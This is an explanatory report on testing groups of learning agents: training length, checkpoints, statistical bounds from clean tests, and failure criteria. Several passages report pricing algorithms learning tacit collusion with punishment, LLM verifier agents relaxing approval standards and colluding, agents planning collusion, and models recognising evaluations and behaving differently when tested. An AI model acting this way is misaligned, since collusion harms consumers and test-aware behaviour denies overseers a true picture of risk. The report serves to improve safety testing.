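Here α is the learning rate, which sets how strongly one experience changes the entry, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose the old value is 4, the profit is 0.3, the highest Q-value in the new state is 5, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The term in brackets is then 5.05, and the entry rises from 4 to about 4.16.

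Learning is slow because the seller changes only one entry per period and needs to visit each one many times. The rival is also experimenting, so the same price earns different profits at different times. Calvano and colleagues reduced exploration gradually by setting the probability of a random price in period t to exp(−βt). With β = 0.00001, that probability is 37% after 100,000 periods, 5% after 300,000 and 0.02% after 850,000.

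Each run ended when each seller's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This took 850,000 periods on average with settings in the middle of the tested range, about 400,000 with little exploration, and several million with a lot. The sellers' final profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The sellers had also learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

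Profits began to rise long before the strategies settled, so a tester could have detected some collusion earlier. The timing matters, though, because prices start high while the sellers choose them at random, then fall towards the competitive level, and rise again as the sellers learn to collude. A tester who checked during the dip would find a competitive market.

Adding sellers also increases the training they need. The table grows to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, so with the same exploration schedule, sellers update each entry much less often. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75%. If every group gets the same training time, large groups will therefore look less collusive, partly because they have learned less.

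If prices changed once an hour, Q-learning's 850,000 periods would take 97 years. This slowness is not very reassuring, because Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, found little evidence that real sellers commonly use Q-learning, and other algorithms can be much faster.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, a newer method, in the same kind of market. The method uses neural networks instead of a table, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, and it learns to explore more where it is less certain. Over 100 seeds, two such sellers reached an average profit gain of about 30% within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of tests at that point, a seller could not gain by undercutting its rival for one period. With four sellers,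 it took about 100,000 periods before punishments made a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable.

Frick also tried an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which reached a profit gain above 80% in around 5,000 periods. But the sellers using it charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could easily have exploited them. How long one algorithm takes to reach high prices is therefore a poor guide to how long another will take, and fast learners may reach them in a different way from slow ones.

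### Collusion that fades

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024; latest version August 2026) studies Q-learning sellers that do not observe past prices. Each seller has only one Q-value per price, so it cannot deliberately punish a rival for an earlier price cut. Simulations have often shown high prices among these sellers anyway, but the paper proves that this collusion eventually disappears if the sellers never stop exploring. As the exploration rate approaches zero, the share of time they spend at the competitive price approaches 100%.

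High prices can still last a very long time, because exploring makes low prices look better than they are. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period at a high price and δ is 0.9. The high price has a Q-value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. One seller tries a very low price and earns 4. The update moves that price's Q-value towards 4 + 0.9 × 100 = 94, because the formula counts future earnings as if the seller returns to the high price. Earning 4 every period at the low price would give a discounted total of only 40.

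When one seller discovers a profitable undercut, the other responds, and the two push prices down. When they reach a price with an inflated Q-value, they earn less than expected, lower their estimate and jump back to higher prices. Each round removes some of the inflation and brings the market closer to lasting competition. But exploring an unprofitable low price can inflate that price's Q-value again.

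Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk. The sellers start L steps away from lasting competition. Each exploratory move takes them one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, or leaves them where they are. When p and q differ, the expected number of moves until they arrive is

L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)ᴸ − 1]

If the distance L is 20, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the sellers arrive after about 180 exploratory moves. Swapping p and q raises this to about 99,500. Doubling L to 40 raises the first number to 380 and the second to more than 330 million.

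A higher discount factor makes the walk longer and backward steps more likely relative to forward ones. The fading time therefore grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors. In some settings, it exceeded the 10 billion periods that Xu and Zhao could simulate. When they prevented at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices, the market became competitive in a manageable time.

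Their proof does not show that the collusion in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would also fade. Those sellers remember the last prices and can punish a cut, and a cartel held together by punishment can be stable if sellers value future profit enough. Collusion that fades and collusion that lasts can look identical in a test of a million periods if the tester records only prices. To distinguish them, a tester can switch off learning, force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other reacts, which a seller without memory cannot do.

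A short test can therefore miss a behaviour that emerges later, as in hide-and-seek, or make a passing behaviour look permanent, as it would here. Xu and Zhao also proved that without exploration, sellers can stay at any shared price forever, so a developer who switches off exploration at release could make a temporary cartel permanent.

### Late changes in language models

When language models are trained together, the late changes reported are mostly breakdowns rather than new strategies. *R-Diverse* (2026) examines systems in which one model writes questions and another learns to solve them. Performance often improves at first and then collapses. One cause is that training encourages variety only within the current batch of questions, so the question writer can return to types it used several rounds earlier. A tester who compares only neighbouring checkpoints could mistake this cycle for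 steady progress.

Models that train alone can also break down late in training, so interaction may not be the cause when models that train together do. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, 2026) found that every standard training method tested on a set of mathematics problems eventually collapsed. The models had come to rely on a single way of reasoning, and other approaches became harder to draw out of them. A developer can test whether a collapse is a group effect by training one of the models for the same time with its partner frozen.

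Language-model agents can also drift while their weights stay fixed. *PROVE* (2026) describes agents that should approve a partner's work only if they have evidence that it is correct. The model gets 86% to 87% of its tasks right, so an agent that withholds approval for lack of evidence usually learns afterwards that the work was correct. Agents write private reflections on this feedback. After reflections in which they relaxed the standard, agents that had been rejecting work approved the next piece 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other reflections.

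This collusion develops in late episodes, once enough feedback has built up. By the definitions used here it depends on running time, but it also matters for training, because developers who train the agents only on early episodes will hardly ever see the behaviour they are trying to remove.

### Which checkpoints to test

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agents at one point in training. The checkpoint that a developer plans to release needs its own test, because results from earlier checkpoints may not apply to it. Comparing it with those checkpoints shows whether a behaviour is new, growing or fading.

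Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a short phase. In hide-and-seek, seekers could use ramps to get into the shelters for only about 10 million episodes before the hiders found a defence. A tester who checked at 90 and 140 million episodes would have found the shelters safe both times. To be sure of catching that phase, the tester would have needed a checkpoint at least every 10 million episodes, which adds up to 38 checkpoints by the time box surfing appeared.

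Saving a checkpoint takes much less work than testing it thoroughly, so a developer can save many, test a few, and go back to the ones in between if the agents' behaviour has changed. Success rates alone won't reveal every change, since the shelters were safe both before and after the ramp phase. Baker and colleagues also recorded how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. The number of locked ramps would have revealed a change between the two tests.

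Agents can also gain an ability and later lose it. Baker and colleagues tested agents from each phase of training on separate tasks. Memory improved through training, but changes in the ability to keep count of hidden objects seemed temporary. Testing only the final agents would not reveal an ability they had gained and lost.

The same score can have different causes at different checkpoints. At five points in training, Frick tested whether a seller could gain by undercutting its rival for one period. The cut brought no gain in 41% of tests at 10,000 periods, 29% at 30,000 and 36% at 50,000. At the first checkpoint, prices were still close to the competitive level, so there was little to gain from a cut. By the last, some sellers had learned to punish undercutting. The rise from 29% to 36% is weak evidence of a trend, because the margins of error overlap (23% to 36% and 30% to 43%).

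If agents will keep learning after release, the developer should also train copies beyond the release point and test those. There is no general rule for how far to go. Doubling the training after ramp defence appeared would have taken the hide-and-seek agents to 220 million episodes, but box surfing didn't appear until 380 million. Testers who already have a particular strategy in mind can use the waiting-time formula to set a minimum. For a 95% chance that one agent tries the strategy at least once, they need about 3/eᵏ attempts.

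### When to stop training

Developers often stop training when the average reward levels off, which is a poor rule for agents that compete. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so the reward curve stays flat if both improve equally. A new skill may not raise a team's reward either. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do it. Ratings based on matches against older versions can show that an agent is improving, but not whether it has a new strategy or is just better at an old one.

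A rising reward curve can also be misleading. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) followed a single language model as it learned to use a search tool. Between about steps 60 and 120, the model's reward kept rising while the probability it gave to correct responses slowly fell. That probability then dropped sharply, and training collapsed.

Watching the agents' strategies is better than watching their reward, but if exploration is fading, a strategy may stay unchanged simply because the agent has stopped exploring. Under the schedule that Calvano and colleagues used, with β = 0.00001, a seller makes only about 35 random choices in the last 100,000 of 850,000 periods. Its table has 3,375 entries, so it barely tests any alternatives.

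Stopping training at the highest score can preserve a good agent, but not reliably. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained single models over several rounds to write code. Within a round, scores often peaked after tens of updates and then collapsed. Lin's rule carried the best checkpoint into the next round and limited that round to the number of updates the previous one had taken to peak, plus three. When the rule was combined with a newer training algorithm, two of three seeds improved, but the third collapsed in the final round. The rule is also unsuitable for finding late behaviour, because it ends training before much of that behaviour could appear.

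Frick instead trained for a fixed number of periods, because sellers can still be changing their strategies when prices already look stable. Testers can also choose the training length before they see any results, then run a few seeds well past it. They should keep the later checkpoints even if the score falls, because they show the effect of continued learning.

### How to state the training time

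Training times can be compared only when they are in the same unit. Kamal and colleagues compare their 2.3 million steps with 25 million "steps" in OpenAI's experiment, but the 25 million were episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps in total. The gap is therefore more than 2,000-fold rather than about 11-fold, and much of it may come from the extra rewards and the different game.

A useful report includes the training time in both episodes and steps, the latest checkpoint tested, the spacing between checkpoints and the number of seeds. It also includes the settings that affect how much agents learn in that time, especially the algorithm, batch size, learning rate and exploration schedule. A higher learning rate does not always make the final behaviour appear sooner. Xu and Zhao found that, at high discount factors, raising the learning rate first shortened the fading time, then lengthened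 it, then shortened it again.

The report should also state which agents trained together, since pricing agents at first lose most of their collusive profit when paired with a new rival. It should say whether the agents will keep learning or exploring after release. For hide-and-seek, a tester might have written: "In three training runs with batches of 64,000, we tested agents every 5 million episodes up to 300 million (72 billion steps) and saw no seeker enter a shelter on a moving box." A developer who planned to train for 400 million episodes would then know that the last 100 million were untested.

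## What a clean test result does and does not show

A test without failures puts an upper bound on how often a group of agents fails, but only under conditions like those in the test. The bound depends on the number of runs and how the tester spread them over configurations.

### How many failures a clean test can hide

A failure criterion is the rule that decides whether a recorded run counts as a failure. Suppose a group fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

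(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/N

With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero, but a group that fails in more than 1% of its runs has less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without complications. After 60 such operations, the complication rate could still be as high as 5%.

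Rare failures need far more runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs to show up at least once with 95% probability. In a million runs after release, the same failure would happen about 100 times. Kaur also worked out how often a system with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures at all:

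| True failure rate | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A clean result is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Suppose a tester considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% per run equally likely. After 520 clean runs, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

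The number of failures after release also depends on how much people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates this number by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries, and notes that the estimate can differ greatly between models with similar benchmark scores. A broader definition of failure also raises the estimate.

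All of this holds only if the tester counts runs correctly. A run with 24 agents is one run, however many decisions they make, because each decision affects the others. Kaur similarly warns that an expert who attacks a model with a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has completed only one trial. Repeating it means starting again from the beginning. If agents keep their memories between runs, the runs are not independent.

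### Why repeats in one configuration mislead

Running one configuration many times can't reveal a failure that occurs only in others. Suppose a share q of all configurations is faulty, for example because their incentives reward price-fixing. Each run of a faulty configuration fails with probability s, and the other configurations never fail. The tester picks m configurations at random and runs each one r times.

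A configuration produces only clean runs if it is sound, which has probability 1 − q, or if it is faulty but the failure happens not to occur in any of the r runs, which has probability q(1 − s)ʳ. The chance that the whole test misses the fault is therefore

(1 − q + q(1 − s)ʳ)ᵐ

With q = 0.01 and s = 0.2, a tester with 1,000 runs could divide them up as follows:

| Configurations | Runs in each | Chance of missing the fault |
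|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.5% |
| 500 | 2 | 16% |
| 200 | 5 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 41% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% |

All six tests have the same number of runs. If the tester runs one configuration 1,000 times, the 3/N rule gives a valid upper bound of 0.3% for that configuration. This bound does not apply to the whole system, because the test had only a 1% chance of including a faulty configuration.

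Repeating a test in the same configuration becomes less useful because each clean run makes it more likely that the configuration is sound. After ten clean runs, the probability that it is faulty has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%, so an eleventh run is about nine times less likely to fail than a first run in a new configuration. The numbers depend on q and s, but spreading a fixed number of runs over more configurations never makes a miss more likely.

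Repeating runs, however many times, does not make up for testing too few configurations. If 1% of configurations are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no faulty ones, and then no amount of testing on that sample will reveal the fault. The 3/N rule therefore applies to configurations as well as to runs. For example, 300 clean configurations put an upper bound of about 1% on the faulty share, provided the tester ran each one often enough to expose a fault.

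Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, found the same limit when planning tests for robots. Their robots open doors and drawers and move objects in IKEA shelves, and a random generator chooses the layout of each shelf. If a robot tries each task J times in each of K layouts, the variance of its measured success rate is

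(σ² + B/J) / K

Here σ² measures how much success differs between layouts, and B measures how much it varies by chance within a layout. More attempts per layout reduce only the second term, while more layouts reduce both.

The formula also applies to the example with q = 0.01 and s = 0.2, where the average failure rate is 0.2%. Testing a thousand configurations once each estimates that rate more accurately than testing a hundred configurations with unlimited repeats, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.20 percentage points respectively.

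A small sample of configurations can also lead a tester to blame the wrong cause. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in notes that agents write to themselves. Each seed set the topic and the false fact as well as the random details of the run, so a new seed was in effect a new configuration. With three seeds, differences between models appeared to explain 94% of the variation and differences between seeds only 2%. With nine seeds, the figures were 14% and 69%.

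### When repeats are worth their cost

Once a tester has found a failure, repeated runs in the same configuration show how often it happens. If the true rate is 20%, 100 runs estimate it with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Repeated runs also test a fix. If the failure occurred in 20% of runs before the fix, the tester needs at least 14 clean runs afterwards, so that an unrepaired system would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

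Repeating tests can also be better than adding configurations when agents have to be trained in each configuration before testing, because the training may take much more computing time than a test run. Suppose it takes as much as 100 runs, and the tester has enough computing time for 11,500 runs. Testing each trained group once allows 113 configurations and misses the fault 80% of the time. Testing each group 15 times allows only 100 configurations but misses the fault 38% of the time.

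*The Implementation Lottery* has to balance similar costs in automated research, where researchers can turn one idea into several programs and run each program with several seeds. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses a standard formula for sampling in two stages. In the notation of the robot tests, with C as the cost of preparing a new configuration and c as the cost of one run, the number of repeats that gives the most accurate average is

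J = √((C/c) × (B/σ²))

For the trained groups, this gives 20 repeats, close to the 15 that are best for finding the fault. If preparing a configuration takes almost no resources, the formula gives less than one repeat, so the tester should run each configuration once.

Testers rarely know q and s in advance. Gläßer and colleagues suggest estimating the variation from a small pilot test, but that doesn't work if the pilot produces no failures. The tester can instead choose the smallest values of q and s that the test ought to detect, and calculate how many configurations and repeats that takes.

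### Tests that differ from real use

The calculations so far assume that the tester samples configurations in the same proportions as users will run them. Kaur points out that without some such link between testing and use, a clean test puts no upper bound on the failure rate after release. Users might almost always encounter the only conditions that cause a failure, even if the test almost never includes them. For example, ten thousand clean runs in markets with five sellers do not limit how often the same agents would collude in markets with three.

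Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. A clean result on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. The mismatch is not necessarily a flaw, because the benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users.

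Simplifying agents' actions and timing in a test can also prevent the failure the tester is looking for. Two agents that edit the same document at the same time after release can overwrite each other's changes. A test harness that makes them take turns prevents this, because each agent sees the other's latest changes before it writes. Anthropic's agents could not have flooded their job queue if the harness had allowed each agent one request per turn. A test market that reveals prices late can prevent a cartel that would be stable if prices were revealed immediately.

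Gläßer and colleagues test physical robots on real shelves because simulators cannot fully reproduce errors in perception, the forces when objects touch, or movements that go wrong. A simulator can also produce a failure that would not happen in reality, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek.

### Averages that hide a bad minority

Even a test with the right configurations can give a false pass if the tester looks only at the average score. Suppose agents share a fishery. One version earns 95 points in every run. Another earns 100 points in 95% of runs and nothing in the other 5%, when the agents catch all the fish. Both average 95, although only the second ever destroys the fishery.

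An average over configurations can be just as misleading. In the example with q = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the system fails in 0.2% of runs overall, but a customer who uses a faulty configuration will see it fail in 20% of runs. An average over the agents within a run can also mislead, because two agents with 50 points each have the same average as a pair in which one takes all 100.

A better measure for such cases is the chance that the system succeeds on every attempt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models this way in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four, with small changes in wording, names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. They then calculated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts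 each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting a whole family of questions right every time averaged 85.8%. The gaps between models widened when the researchers required consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistent success.

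If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A tester needs other versions of a question to find the consistent errors, and repeats of the same question to find the occasional ones.

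Among the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions produced only 11 errors in total. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task reliably.

These results come from single models answering one question at a time. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. A group of agents might correct such errors by checking each other's work, or it might pass them on and build on them. Kelly and colleagues tested neither possibility.

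### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Agents that are each safe on their own can still fail as a group, as the delivery robots did. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations test groups of agents in stages, starting with simulations and moving gradually to settings where a failure could do more harm.

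Test results for individual agents are especially misleading when a developer combines them by assuming that the agents fail independently. Suppose three agents check a piece of work, and each misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of errors would get past all three. If they share one underlying model and always overlook the same errors, 10% get past all three, and the second and third checks add nothing.

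Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In question families where at least three models made errors, Kelly and colleagues found that the hardest question accounted for an average of 61% of wrong answers. The figure would have been 43% if each model's errors had fallen on random questions in the family. A developer should therefore measure how often all the checkers miss the same error, instead of multiplying their individual error rates.

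Some groups include agents from several organisations, so no single developer can test the whole group without the others' help. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that interactions between such agents can cause failures outside any one organisation's controls. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could each pass every test its owner runs and still fail when they negotiate with each other.

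### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better in a test because it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about every record. They chose the questions separately for each model because a question that works well with one model can work badly with another.

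The researchers scored the models by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

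Evidence is mixed on whether thoughts about being tested change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which adding such thoughts to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that such edits had at most a small effect on the answers of models with publicly available weights.

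*SayDo* (2026) looked for signs that models suspected a test when they were given dangerous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of cases that required a single reply and 6% of cases in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others. This difference does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, because some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse.

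Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would not hide a failure this common. With suspicion in a fifth of episodes, a tester would measure an unsafe rate of 36% instead of 39%. But a model that recognises a test does not always show this in its written reasoning, and suspicion could have a larger effect on other behaviours.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of real runs, recognises 90% of tests, and never fails in a test it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure, compared with 5% if it failed as often in tests as in real runs. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the failure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise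 the evaluation.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare failure before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful requests to single language models, such as asking for instructions to make a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses a request in every test may still have a small probability of answering it, which the researchers call the request's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text, even if the model never produced that answer.

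The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to predict how high the probability will be for even rarer requests. The researchers take the ten highest probabilities and fit a straight line between ln n and −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability that only 1 in n requests reaches or exceeds. They then extend the line to larger n. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n becomes ten times larger.

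Suppose a test of 1,000 requests finds that the tenth highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, as n rose from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold, it will be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

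When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Of all their forecasts of the worst misuse request, 34% were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities was too low 72% of the time.

Applying this to groups of agents would take a lot of computation, because a tester usually can't calculate the probability of a group failure without running the group many times. Jones and colleagues also needed many samples when they counted any useful harmful answer instead of one exact text. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million in total. Ten runs per configuration would not be enough, because a tester would probably see ten clean runs whether the failure rate was 1% or one in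 a million.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a more efficient way to measure failures that safety training has made rare. They compare the model's word choices before and after that training, then push them in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate at that point and calculate how much rarer the failure is in the unadjusted safety-trained models. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, the method can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

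This method estimates how often a model fails on given prompts, which corresponds to s in the configuration calculation. It does not estimate q, the share of faulty configurations. If a sharp boundary separates the faulty configurations from the rest, a tester also cannot find q by extending the line from Jones and colleagues' method.

Suppose the 1,000 requests in the example were instead 1,000 configurations of a group, and that 0.1% of all configurations lie beyond such a boundary and fail in 20% of runs. There is a 37% chance that the test includes none of them. If it includes none, the ten highest probabilities would all come from configurations on the safe side, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would still be 1.7%. But about 100 of those 100,000 configurations would fail in 20% of runs. Running the original 1,000 more times would measure their failure rates more precisely but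 would not reveal the configurations beyond the boundary.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the most extreme cases, and they did not study what happens when requests after release differ from those in the test. Their method is more promising where risk rises gradually, as aggression can do in the game Gathering when apples become scarcer.

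## Deciding what to measure when the behaviour is not known in advance

The calculations in the previous section all start from a count of failed runs, and that count depends on the failure criterion. If the criterion doesn't cover a behaviour, even a million runs in the right configurations will show no failures. A tester can detect failures with an explicit rule, a threshold on reward, statistics of what the agents do, a comparison with earlier runs, or a person or language model who reads the record. Each method needs less advance knowledge of the failure than the one before.

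### Explicit rules

An explicit rule, such as "no two robots may collide", defines a failure exactly, so code can check it in every run and nobody needs to argue about the result. But the rule misses any failure the tester did not think of. For example, two delivery robots stuck in a doorway would pass the collision check because they never touch.

Even a tester who knows what behaviour to look for may write a rule that misidentifies it. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 10 per unit and would charge 14 if they competed. To catch price-fixing, the tester forbids them to charge the same price above cost for ten periods in a row. This rule flags competing sellers who both charge 14 and misses colluding sellers who charge 19 and 20. A rule against discussing prices would also miss the collusion in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the sellers had no way to communicate.

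Agents can also discuss a plan and not carry it out. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of language-model agents that divided up work such as software tickets and hospital transfers. The researchers used a language model to score the agents' messages, and separately measured the effect of the agents' actions. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". This would count as a failure under a rule about messages, but a rule about actions would miss the attempt.

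For actions, Nakamura and colleagues call a group of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its choices lower the whole team's score by at least Δ compared with normal operation. Suppose the team normally scores 100 and Δ is 10. Two agents that divert work for their own purposes and bring the score down to 85 meet the definition. So do two honest agents that misread the task and cause the same loss, but a pair whose scheme lowers the score by only 8 points does not.

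### Reward thresholds

To test agents with a reward threshold, a tester has to decide what score is good enough but doesn't have to list possible failures. Terry (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward threshold for Harvest, a game in which 16 agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster if there are other apples nearby, and never grow back if the whole patch is bare. Terry accepted any group with an average reward of at least 40. Some of the accepted groups had stripped large areas and then wandered around looking for more apples.

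Suppose agents who leave enough apples to regrow can collect 60 each, and the threshold for passing is 40 each. A group that clears the whole orchard halfway through the episode, collecting 45 each, passes. In a poorer orchard, where even careful agents can collect only 35 each, the careful group fails.

### Behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) start from the problem that scores can hide differences in behaviour. In *Position*, they argue that developers should study AI agents as scientists study animals and people. Their unit of study is the agent in its environment, not the model alone, because an agent that is cautious by itself may take risks when it has competitors.

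In one example, two customer-service agents both receive "satisfied" ratings. One asks questions and works out a solution with the customer. The other immediately offers a full refund, which may encourage people to complain without a good reason. To tell the agents apart, a tester can give both of them complaints of varying difficulty. If an agent's conversations are equally long however difficult the complaint is, it is probably following a fixed script.

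Cherep and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let M(π) be the score of policy π, and φ(π) the property the tester cares about, here whether the agent adapts to the complaint. The score does not identify the property if two policies can have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test adds a measurement B, taken from the record of the agent's actions, such that

φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂)

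In the example, B is how much the length of the conversation changes with the difficulty of the complaint.

The main weakness of this definition is that somebody has to name φ first. Cherep and colleagues reject adding more objectives to the score, partly because that requires someone to have already identified the property, but their own definition requires this too. They propose that developers re-examine released agents to discover new properties, but they give no method for doing so, and by then the agents are already in use.

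The definition also sets no limit on false alarms. If B is the complete record of every action, it satisfies the condition for any property that affects what the agent does, but it also differs between two agents whenever they differ in some harmless way. Choosing which features of the record to keep is hard, and the paper offers little guidance for groups of agents. Its only multi-agent case study is Concordia, a framework for simulating human behaviour.

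### Statistics of what agents do

Testers can record simple quantities without deciding beforehand which values are bad, as Baker and colleagues did when they counted moved and locked objects in hide-and-seek. Other statistics measure coordination directly. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) includes a test of whether three agents together provide information about the goal that no two of them provide:

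G₃ = I₃ − max(I₁₂, I₁₃, I₂₃)

I₃ is the information, in bits, that the three agents' choices together give about the goal, and I₁₂, I₁₃ and I₂₃ are the same quantity for each pair of agents.

Suppose three agents each choose left or right at random, and the group succeeds if an even number of them choose left. Any two choices give no information about the result, but all three determine it, so G₃ is 1 bit. Now suppose two of the agents always copy the third, and the group succeeds if all three choose left. Any pair of choices then determines the result, so G₃ is 0. G₃ therefore doesn't detect agents that all copy one another, which could be the behaviour a tester of pricing agents is worried about.

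Statistics like this can also be high when nothing useful is happening. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which recommends them, describes Riedl's experiment, in which groups of ten agents had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. With plain instructions, the groups scored high on a related measure of joint information over time, but the agents' guesses were hardly aligned.

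Riedl compares each measured value with values from shuffled data to see whether it could be due to chance. A tester who tracks 40 independent statistics, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of at least one false alarm when there is no real effect. A stricter cut-off reduces this risk but makes real effects easier to miss.

Changing agents' internal estimates can reveal more than watching their behaviour. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents that first estimate concepts people can understand, such as which way a teammate is facing, and then use those estimates to choose an action. If replacing the estimates about teammates with false ones does not lower the team's score, the agents are probably working independently. The method can also detect "lazy" agents that leave the work to others, but it covers only the concepts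 that the designer built in.

### Comparison with earlier runs

A tester who can't say in advance which behaviour is bad can still look for behaviour that is new. One way is to describe each run by a few numbers and flag any run that is far from all earlier ones. Suppose a delivery robot stood still for between 0 and 3 steps in earlier runs, and the tester flags any run that differs from the closest earlier run by more than 2 steps. The tester would then flag a run in which the robot stood still for 15 steps, whether it was stuck or letting a person pass.

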